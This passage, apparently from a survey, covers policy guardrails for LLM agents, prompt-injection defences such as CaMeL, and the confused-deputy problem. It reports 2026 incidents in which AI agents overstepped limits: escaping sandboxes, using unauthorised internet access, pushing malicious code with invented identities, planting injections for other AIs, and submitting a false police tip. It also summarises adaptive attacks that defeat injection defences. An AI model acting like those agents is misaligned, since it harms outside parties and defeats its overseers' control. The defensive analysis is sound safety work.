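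As with Soteria, the same rules define a violation and block it. A language model that judged the conversations against the full written policy found violations in 9.7% of them without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. An audit of the remaining cases found some requirements missing from the Lean rules and some mistakes by the judge.

Yu and colleagues avoided this circularity by counting violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. On the airline tasks in τ²-bench, 66.3% of an unguarded agent's changes to the database broke a rule, compared with 2.6% under the compiled gate. On the retail tasks, the figures were 30.8% and 6.9%. The counts depend on how the rules are interpreted, and the unguarded airline figure drops to 36.8% if one "yes" from the customer can cover several announced changes.

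Shi and colleagues tested Progent by measuring how often attacks succeeded when attackers planted instructions in material the agent reads. On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though a simulated user approved every request to widen the policy. When a person reviewed the policies instead, the rate was zero. Only 6% of policy revisions needed approval, so this review would not interrupt people often.

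Wang and colleagues report that handwritten AgentSpec rules caught over 90% of risky programs from a coding agent. By their counts, the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs the agent tried to run, or 79%. The share rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the test was meant to provoke. A manual inspection then let through 58 of the flagged programs as harmless. In a household simulation, the rules stopped every hazardous task and reduced success on safe ones from 58.6% to 54.3%.

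### Checks that raise task success

A guardrail that blocks actions can help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, July 2026) reported that GPT-4o-mini completed 42.0% of the airline tasks with four short handwritten checks and 29.6% without them. The gain was almost the same in a repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs.

The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a booking that the policy protects, the tool reports success and the final database is wrong. In 78% of the failed runs, the database was wrong and no tool had reported an error. A check that reads the booking and blocks the cancellation gives the agent a chance to do something else. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, any change was too small to distinguish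 from chance.

The gain disappears when the tools already enforce the rules. On eight retail tasks where the tool returns an error for a forbidden cancellation, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that may be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues recommend leaving out redundant checks or building the rule into the tool. They also warn that a refusal does not always help. On one task, the agent kept running into the same check and failed all five times.

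### Missing rules

All of these systems miss violations that their rules don't describe. The NOMOS gate let through 40 violations in retail, and 21 of them broke one of two policy sentences that the compiler had not turned into rules, one about where a refund may go and the other about exchanging an item for itself. The compiler had drawn candidate rules from only 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Yu and colleagues reply that such gaps can at least be listed and measured, which is harder with a model's mistakes. But this is true only of sentences in a reference list, and theirs lacked these two until an audit found them.

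Blocking by default catches more, but it depends on permissions that fit the task. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on a second benchmark, where they allowed the agent to read records but not change them. The success rate of attacks made directly through the agent's instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. They acknowledge that this setting overstates the protection a usable policy would give.

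Progent is designed to fit permissions to each task, but a user's request may not contain enough detail for this. Yu and colleagues reran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller open model, and 5.6% of attacks succeeded. Three-quarters of the successful attacks came from two tasks in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the account. A policy derived from such a request can't restrict the recipient, so it allows payment to the attacker's account. NOMOS enforced a general rule that payments may go only to people whom the user has named or paid before, and no money reached the attacker. For one of the two bills, the legitimate account number appeared only in the bill itself, so NOMOS blocked the legitimate payment too.

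On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where agents often have to act on names and links they find by reading, a similar rule stopped every attack but reduced success on legitimate tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and a more permissive policy might have reduced success less.

### Mistakes in translation

A rule can also differ in meaning from the sentence it was based on. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules, it turned a guideline against pouring liquids where that would be unsafe into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. For a self-driving car, it wrote a rule that applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Its rules prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while handwritten rules did so in all eight. Wang and colleagues say people should state requirements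 more precisely, and they intend users to review generated rules.

Some translation errors would stop an agent from working at all. The model in *NOMOS* turned the instruction to authenticate a customer before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. The compiler now looks for such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate airline rules and 13% of the candidate retail rules. When Yu and colleagues turned off all these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

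Comparing rules with the tool list can't detect a rule that works but means the wrong thing. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when the company needs them. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying old conversations through the gate, which would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. Replay is an easy test to run, but it finds only rules that block too much, so a rule that never blocks anything would pass.

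People make these mistakes too. Reddy and colleagues tested a handwritten baggage check, and 40 of its 42 refusals blocked calls that the correct solution requires. Their handwritten cancellation check made 161 refusals, all correct, and accounted for nearly all the gain in task success. The airline policy lets basic-economy passengers change cabin but not flights, and the compiled NOMOS rule wrongly blocks cabin changes too. The handwritten rules that Yu and colleagues used for comparison contain the same error, so the comparison could not reveal it.

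The proofs in LeanGuard show that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of the Lean rules for every possible history of events. Sankar and colleagues say the proofs do not catch errors or omissions in translating the written policy into Lean.

### Rules about meaning

A database can show whether a booking is in basic economy, but determining whether the user asked for a particular action requires interpreting language, which the gate in NOMOS does crudely. For most actions other than payments, it looks for a verb of change, such as "update" or "pay", in the user's messages. On one travel task, the user had asked the agent to send an email, and the gate then allowed a calendar entry that an attacker had requested. It also refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" was not on its list of verbs.

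The designers mostly reply by narrowing their claims. Reddy and colleagues restrict their method to rules that a program can decide from the current data and the proposed call. They leave legal interpretation and ambiguous cases to other mechanisms. LeanGuard covers only the part of each policy that a check on tool calls can enforce, so an agent can still give a patient dangerous advice. KAoS lets developers plug in classifiers for message content, such as Arabello's submarine filter, but someone still has to write them.

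AgentSpec can hand a doubtful case to a person or a language model. A model can understand a sentence that a simple check misreads, but it also gets plain facts wrong. When Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review a sample of 160 database changes, it disagreed with their handwritten rules on 77. In 30 of those cases, the model was wrong according to the records. For instance, it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. Another 43 depended on how the policy was interpreted, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes. A company can settle that question with a clearer policy, which would help both the rules and the model.

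### Rules in the prompt

A rule in the prompt needs no vocabulary or compiler, and it can be as broad as "be considerate to bereaved customers", which none of these systems could express. But an agent may still break the rule. In *NOMOS*, the unguarded agent had the airline's whole policy in its prompt, yet 66.3% of its changes broke a rule. That agent used a small model. Stronger models do better, but the checks of Reddy and colleagues still blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs with GPT-5.2.

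Reminders help agents resist attacks somewhat. In the banking tests, attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time with no defence, 36.5% when markers set off the text that tools returned, and 31.9% when the harness repeated the user's request after each tool call. Repeating the request did not reduce success on legitimate tasks. The NOMOS gate stopped every attack but appeared to reduce success on legitimate tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%, though this drop could be due to chance because there were only 16 tasks.

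Reddy and colleagues did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have matched their checks, so a prompt alone might achieve some of the gain they found. It would probably not help in one of their cases, in which a customer lies about a booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids, because the model's mistake is accepting the customer's claim, not overlooking the rule. Agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, which read the booking from the database, and in at most one of 16 without them.

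## Limiting what an agent can reach and whom it obeys

A customer who lies to an airline's agent can gain only what the agent has the power to grant. If the agent has no tool for cancelling bookings, a customer can't get one cancelled by lying to it about a sick relative. Security researchers have worked since the early 1970s on limits of this kind, which hold however a program behaves. They also found that a program can do serious damage with its legitimate powers if an outsider can direct how it uses them. Language models have made this misdirection much easier.

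### Confinement and least privilege

Lampson (1973), in *A note on the confinement problem*, asked how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. Suppose a company runs its confidential accounts through another firm's program. An operating system can stop the program from saving a copy where that firm can read it or sending the figures in a message. It is harder to stop the program from encoding a few figures in the amount it bills for its services, or from slowing the whole machine down in a pattern that another program can detect. Lampson used the term "covert channel" for routes like the slowdown, which were not designed to carry information.

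His safest rule was total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so he also allowed calls to programs that are either trusted or confined themselves. An agent that can browse the web satisfies neither rule. Fetching a page also sends information out, because the site's owner receives the requested address, which can contain a password.

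Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out design principles for protecting stored information. Under the best known of these, least privilege, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from both mistakes and attacks, so nobody has to predict which will happen. The principle suits coding agents well because they seldom need access to anything outside the project folder, and much of the damage that Zhong and colleagues collected occurred outside it.

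The principle of least privilege suits a general assistant less well because the assistant's job is broad. Even the smallest set of privileges needed to "deal with my email" includes reading private messages and writing to strangers.

### Programs that travelled between machines

In the 1990s, mobile agents and small programs embedded in web pages meant that computer owners routinely had to run strangers' code. The usual protection was a sandbox. The original sandbox for Java, a programming language that many web pages used, kept a downloaded program away from the user's files and let it open network connections only to the server it came from. Many language-model agents today have less restricted network access.

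Necula and Lee (1998) applied proof-carrying code to mobile agents in *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code*. The owner of the receiving machine publishes a safety policy written in formal logic, and the agent's author sends the program with a proof that it satisfies the policy. The machine derives from the program a formula that must be true for the program to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes it. Checking a proof is quick and mechanical, even though finding one can be very hard. The owner doesn't need to trust the author or whoever carried the code, because if someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still satisfies the policy.

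Soteria's check of a language model's plan is loosely similar, but nobody can attach such a proof to the model itself, because there is no known way to derive a formula from its weights that means it will never forward a payslip.

The agent also needed protection from the machines it visited. A mobile agent might collect fares from three airlines in turn. The third airline's computer runs the agent, so it can read the two earlier offers and delete the cheaper one. *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts* (Sander and Tschudin, 1998) proposed encrypting the agent's calculation so that the host could carry it out without understanding it. The method worked for polynomials and ratios of polynomials, far less than a shopping agent needs.

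A language-model agent usually stays on its owner's machine and takes in material from strangers. An airline's website can't edit the agent's memory directly, but the text of its page enters the context that the model uses to choose its next action. The airline therefore has some of the influence that a hostile host would have had over an agent running on its machine.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

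*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also wrote to a file called STAT, in the company's own directory, to record which language features people used, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in that directory. The directory also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission, the operating system let it open BILL, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

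| The compiler writes | Who chose the file | Whose authority should apply | Authority the system accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics to STAT | Tymshare's programmer | The compiler's | The compiler's | Correct |
| Debugging output to the customer's own file | The customer | The customer's | The customer's | Correct |
| Debugging output to BILL | The customer | The customer's, which does not cover BILL | The compiler's | Billing records lost |

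The compiler was a deputy with authority from two sources, and it had no way to state which authority it was using. Hardy found problems with each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to the company's directory, but some customers had a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse to write to BILL, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to declare which of its two authorities it was using, then found that some programs needed more than two. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

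Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT. A customer who wanted debugging output would hand over a capability for the file that should receive it. A customer with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to hand over, so the compiler wouldn't need to check any names.

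Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks and proved that capabilities alone can't always guarantee it (*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*). They related the definition to information-flow integrity, which requires that untrusted data not influence what a trusted part of the system does. One remedy they studied was tracking where each value came from.

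### The same mistake in an email assistant

Suppose an email assistant can read its owner's mailbox and send messages from the owner's account. The owner asks for a summary of the morning's mail. In one message, a stranger asks the assistant to forward the owner's latest payslip to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the mail server receives an ordinary request from an authorised account and carries it out. The stranger has chosen an action and had it carried out with the owner's authority, as the customer did with the compiler's.

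Least privilege solves this version of the problem. The assistant only needs to read the morning's messages to summarize them, so the harness can deny it access to the payslips and permission to send mail. But the next day the owner says, "Reply to anyone who is waiting for a document from me." The assistant now needs permission to read mail, open documents and send them, all within the same task.

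Capabilities help less here than they did at Tymshare. There, a programmer had written the compiler to use the customer's capability for debugging output, and nothing the customer typed could change that. In the assistant, the model's output determines which document goes with which address, and the stranger's message is part of the model's input. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, therefore described language models as inherently confusable deputies and doubted that anyone would ever fully fix the problem.

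### Instructions and data in one stream

The model receives the owner's request and the results of tool calls as a single sequence of text, and an outsider may have written any of those results. Markers separate the parts, but they are also text. The model learned what they mean from examples, so it usually follows them, but this isn't guaranteed.

Database programmers once had a similar problem. A website that pasted a visitor's name into a database command could run any command the visitor typed in the name field. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. Developers can train it to give less weight to instructions in tool results, which makes misdirection less likely but still possible. A model that ignored such text entirely could not summarise it.

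Prompt injection is text that an agent reads as part of its material but that the model treats as an instruction. People were already typing such text directly into chatbots in 2022. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of the indirect form, in which the attacker leaves the text where an application will retrieve it. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot and on their own test applications, and classified the possible harms, including data theft, fraud, the spread of malware and distorted summaries. They argued that retrieved text could act like code that a stranger runs on the user's machine. Most chatbots at the time could do little besides search and answer, so the argument mattered more once models had access to email accounts and shells.

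### CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, assumed that a model which reads hostile text may follow any instruction in it. Their system, CaMeL, therefore puts the protection in the ordinary program around the model.

Suppose the owner says, "Send Mira the June budget. Her address is in Monday's meeting notes." CaMeL handles the request in four steps.

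1. A *privileged* model, which sees the owner's request and the list of tools but none of the retrieved data, writes a short program:

```
notes   = read_file("monday-notes")
address = extract("Mira's email address", notes)
budget  = read_file("june-budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

2. An interpreter runs the program line by line. For the second line it calls a *quarantined* model, which reads the notes and returns an address. This model has no tools. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, the worst it can do is make the model return the wrong address.

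3. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. When it computes a new value *v* from the values x₁, …, xₙ, it combines their labels:

sources(v) = sources(x₁) ∪ … ∪ sources(xₙ),
readers(v) = readers(x₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ).

4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy for email might require every recipient to be among the permitted readers of everything in the message.

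If the owner has already shared the budget with Mira, its readers are the owner and Mira, so Mira's real address passes the check. If someone has replaced it in the notes with a stranger's address, the check fails, and CaMeL can block the message or ask the owner. If the email also quotes the notes, which the owner, Mira and a colleague, Tom, may all read, the readers of the combined message are {owner, Mira, Tom} ∩ {owner, Mira} = {owner, Mira}, so the assistant can't send it to Tom.

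The first two steps would not have been enough without the labels. In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between a privileged model and a quarantined one. With that split, hostile text can't add a step to the plan, but it can still change the address that the plan uses. The labels deal with this by tracking where values come from, much as Rajani and colleagues had suggested.

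Like Schneider's monitors, CaMeL can't determine whether a message leaks a secret, so it enforces a stricter rule, which causes false alarms. For example, a message that says only "the budget is attached to the other email" may inherit the budget's label although it reveals no figures.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox permits outgoing email, an injected instruction can still send sensitive data in a plausible message, while CaMeL can refuse that message because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticises CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python for its plans, because Python's flexible types and error handling make it difficult to prove in advance where information will flow. It suggests using a small special-purpose language with bounded loops and simple conditions instead.

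### What CaMeL costs and what it leaves open

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in force, while the same kind of agent completed 84% without any defence. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text by which providers charge. These are modest drawbacks for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, although the benchmark doesn't measure the work of writing policies or the burden on the owner of handling requests for approval.

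Designs of this type can't do some of the tasks that many people want an assistant for. If the owner says, "Do whatever the landlord asks in this email," the steps have to come from the landlord's text, which the planning model isn't allowed to see.

CaMeL also doesn't stop hostile text from corrupting an answer. A planted sentence can make the quarantined model report that the landlord has waived the rent, and the program breaks no information-flow rule if it only shows this to the owner. Lampson's covert channels also remain. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that an outsider may learn something private from how many requests a plan makes, or from whether it stops with an error. Their stricter mode, in which values inherit the labels of the conditions that led to them, closes some of these channels but blocks more legitimate actions.

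### Defences against attackers who adapt

Most other defences rely on a model to recognise or resist hostile text. Their published results often looked excellent because the tests used attacks that predated the defence.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, designed new attacks for each of eight defences and succeeded more than half the time against every one. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences with automated search and human attackers. Over 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the twelve, although success rates for the majority had originally been reported as near zero. Yu and colleagues later compared their NOMOS gate with two of these defences, one that puts markers around tool results and one that repeats the user's request.

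Part of the difference is that an attacker who fails to get past a filter can reword the text and try again, and needs fewer attempts if they can see how the filter responds. Retrying achieves much less against a check on labels or account numbers, because such a check doesn't depend on wording. The check may have a flaw that an attacker can exploit every time, but rewording a request doesn't create one.

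The best relevant results of 2026 come from checks of the same type. The NOMOS gate stopped every attack on AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks, but it prevented far more legitimate work on Slack than on banking, because the Slack tasks consist largely of acting on what other people wrote. The amount of legitimate work lost to such checks therefore seems to depend mainly on how much of the work requires taking directions from strangers. Checks that leave the decision to a model remain vulnerable. For example, a false claim of approval worked on most of Ray's judges.

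### Agents that reached the real internet

In most of the 2026 incidents at AI laboratories, agents working on a task met an obstacle and got around it in a way nobody had authorised, with no outside attacker involved.

| Where it happened | State of the internet connection | What agents did |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI evaluation, disclosed in July | Sealed off | Used an unknown flaw to get out of the sandbox |
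| Evaluations that a partner built for Anthropic | Open by mistake | Gained unauthorised access to real systems, in four incidents |
| A UK government cybersecurity test, July | Open on purpose | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs |
| Anthropic's evaluations and internal use, reported in October | Open for ordinary tasks | Got around access limits and submitted a sensitive form |

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July. A fourth turned up in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as severe.

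In all four incidents, the prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal and partly to motivated reasoning. The models may have interpreted signs of a real network in ways that let them keep believing in the simulation. Anthropic also blamed itself for relying on the environment's configuration as the only layer of defence.

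One of its remedies is that evaluators should now write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access." If an agent finds that the connection is open, the new wording still forbids using it, whereas the old wording is false and sets no limit.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, had left its connection open so that agents could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attempted the challenge in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, most of them in one sustained effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

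In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. An agent also tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might follow them, a form of prompt injection. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour. It found no resulting harm in the outside world, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on people's vigilance.

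No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox. The damage could have come entirely through the connection that AISI had provided, and a sandbox doesn't prevent harm through a connection it allows. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible within its limits, but agents also misbehaved in runs with a correct prompt. When AISI replayed the scenario in an October follow-up, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, so a mistaken belief in a simulation doesn't fully explain the behavior either. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

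These were all cybersecurity exercises, which reward persistence in getting around obstacles. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, is more worrying in one respect because it includes everyday tasks. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, explains that most cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked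 around the restriction when it should have stopped.

The form that attracted most attention belonged to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page collected tips about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a false one. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, almost twelve weeks later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Least privilege would have prevented the submission with little effort, since an agent can practise on copies of web pages that send nothing to anyone.

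### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations in August and built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default, verify the sandbox before each evaluation, and confirm that the task has a solution. Its own computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless someone has allowed it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for all internal evaluations after the October findings.

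AISI still considers internet access necessary for some tests, but evaluators must now justify it each time. It is adding detailed network controls to its cybersecurity tests, along with monitors that can block an action during a run. Its security team had caught the problem only through general monitoring.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 23 October it announced that frontier models would have no internet access during training. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) connects this decision to a series of incidents. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline replacements for the resources that models need, and a large test in which OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new boundaries.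 The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to pass messages between isolated tasks. Lampson had worried about such message passing in 1973, and AISI had seen something like it in July, when one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extends the controls from research to staff use and then to public release. Models in training stay in sandboxes without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models keep testing the containment. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also halt jobs centrally.

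Disconnecting an agent works for training and for many tests, but an email assistant that can't send email is of little use to most customers. Anthropic thinks that clearer statements of the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of its October cases. It says it combines training, classifiers and other defences because users give agents ambiguous tasks every day.

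## Deciding when an agent should ask a person

An agent with an ambiguous task can ask the user what they meant. But the question interrupts the user, who may be away or may answer without reading it properly. In *adjustable autonomy*, the right to decide passes between agent and person depending on the situation. Researchers at the University of Southern California tried it on themselves in 2000, and their software assistants' mistakes led them to develop a way to calculate when a question is worth asking.

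### The Electric Elves

Almost a dozen software assistants ran day and night at the university's Information Sciences Institute from June to December 2000. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) call the deployment successful and say it taught them a good deal about privacy, autonomy and social norms in an office. Each assistant was called Friday, after Robinson Crusoe's servant, and worked for one person. It rescheduled meetings when its owner was running late, offered its owner as a speaker for research talks, ordered lunch, and posted its owner's whereabouts on a web page. It could reach its owner through a dialog box on a workstation, a handheld computer or a mobile phone. Together, the assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings.

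Friday most often had to predict whether its owner would get to a meeting on time. The owner was usually the better judge, but constant questions would have been a nuisance. While Friday waited for an answer, other people might also be waiting in the meeting room.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, explain how Friday first learned when to ask. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked its owner what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. From the answers it learned two decision trees, each a series of questions about the recorded facts that leads to a choice. One tree selected an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take it or ask the owner.

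Early tests went well, but a Friday that had learned to ask would wait for an answer indefinitely. Colleagues turned up to meetings and sat there while somebody's Friday waited for a reply that never came. The researchers therefore added a time limit: if the owner had not replied within five minutes, Friday acted on its own. This helped, but running the system around the clock led to four failures that Scerri and his co-authors call dramatic:

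- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- One Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk that he didn't want to give. It had again generalised from a few examples, and it acted when the time limit expired.

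If no one answered within five minutes, Friday had to make a decision it had judged itself unfit to make, with little more information than when it had decided to ask. Scerri and his co-authors thought the trees might eventually have learned to handle such cases, but only with a very large amount of training data.

### Asking as a decision problem

The redesigned Friday compared sequences of moves, which Scerri and colleagues call transfer-of-control strategies. In their notation, A means the agent decides, H(5) means the human has five minutes to decide, and D means the agent changes the arrangement with other people, for instance by postponing the meeting. The five-minute rule is the strategy H(5)A. Friday could also follow a longer strategy, H(5)DH(5)A, in which it asks the person, postpones the meeting, asks again and then decides.

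Four things determine how good a strategy is:

- The quality of each party's decision, EQ(t), is the value of a right decision and the cost of a wrong one, weighted by how likely each is. It may change with time *t*, since people know better whether they will be late as the meeting approaches.
- The chance of a reply, P(t), says how likely the person is to answer at each moment.
- The cost of waiting, W(t), grows until some deadline, after which no further harm is done.
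- The option to buy time, D, has a price of its own. In return it moves the deadline away, so that waiting becomes cheap again for a while.

For the strategy that gives the human until time T and then lets the agent decide, the expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) · [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + [1 − ∫₀ᵀ P(t) dt] · [EQ_A(T) − W(T)].

The integral at the start covers the case where a reply comes in time, and the rest covers the case where none does. The agent calculates the same kind of sum for other strategies and follows the best one.

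Suppose Friday makes the wrong decision 20% of the time when it acts alone, and a wrong decision costs 20. Acting alone then costs 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. If it asks, everyone waits for five minutes, which costs 1. (For simplicity, the full five minutes count even if the answer comes early.) The owner replies half the time and is always right. Asking with a time limit therefore costs

1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

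After a silence, Friday could also postpone the meeting at a cost of 0.5 and ask again, instead of deciding at once. This brings the total down to

1 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 3) = 2.75.

The best strategy depends on what a mistake would cost.

| Cost of a wrong decision | Act alone | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, ask again, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 100 | 20 | 11 | 6.75 |

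Once the old version of Friday had decided to ask, it used the middle strategy for everything, from a chat with a colleague to a meeting with the director.

The example also shows how an agent can postpone a meeting 50 times. If Friday gets no reply, it can act, with a penalty of 4, or postpone and ask again, with a penalty of 3 plus the penalty for postponing. If every postponement adds 0.5, the total is 3.5, so postponing always looks better. In reality, people find each delay more annoying than the last. Scerri and colleagues made the penalty for postponing depend on how often the meeting had already moved, and set it so high for a fourth delay that Friday would never choose one.

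### How the redesign worked in practice

People in their offices took five minutes on average to answer. They took an hour if Friday reached them on a handheld computer, and about two days if the question was whether to give a talk. The best strategy therefore changed as the owner moved around. To account for this, Friday modelled each meeting as a Markov decision process with about 2,800 states, which combined facts such as the owner's location, the time left and the number of earlier delays. An algorithm worked out the best action for every state in advance.

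For a small meeting with the owner in the office, the model gave acting alone a utility of 14.8, asking and then acting 41.9, and adding a postponement 42.05. Waiting indefinitely scored −277. For a large meeting with the owner out of the building, asking first was worth no more than acting alone, and adding a postponement cut the utility by about half. Friday asked most when the value placed on other people's time was in the middle of the range. At low values, mistakes did little harm, so Friday had little reason to ask, and at very high values it couldn't risk getting no reply.

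Some decisions didn't need the full model. The stakes of choosing a speaker hardly varied from week to week, and three lines of code that asked a person and then acted closed the bidding at nearly the same time as the model did.

Users could also set constraints that Friday had to obey whatever the consequences, much like KAoS policies. Some forbade it to move meetings to lunchtime, and others required it to ask a person in certain situations. The software then ruled out any action that might later lead to a forbidden state. Ten constraints collected from all the users removed 1,180 of 2,760 states.

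None of the four failures happened again. Friday's remaining mistakes were mostly questions asked a few minutes too early. For most users, the agent made at least half of the delays without being told to. This is encouraging evidence from real use, but it comes from ten people in one research group, including the system's designers, who set the costs by hand. The system also had drawbacks. Some people began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late. The web page showed colleagues where users were all day, and users worried about the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch.

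The calculation also assumed that any reply from the owner would be correct, which was reasonable when the question was whether the owner would be at a meeting.

### What a permission prompt is worth

Claude Code originally asked for permission before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). This is strategy H in the notation from 2000, with no time limit. It suits a coding agent better than it suited Friday, because an agent that stops at a prompt overnight wastes time but doesn't keep a roomful of people waiting. The quality of the person's answer is in doubt, however.

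Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and figures Anthropic published in August 2026 put the rate at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would also approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them for approval, which suggests that people do object when they have something substantial to read.

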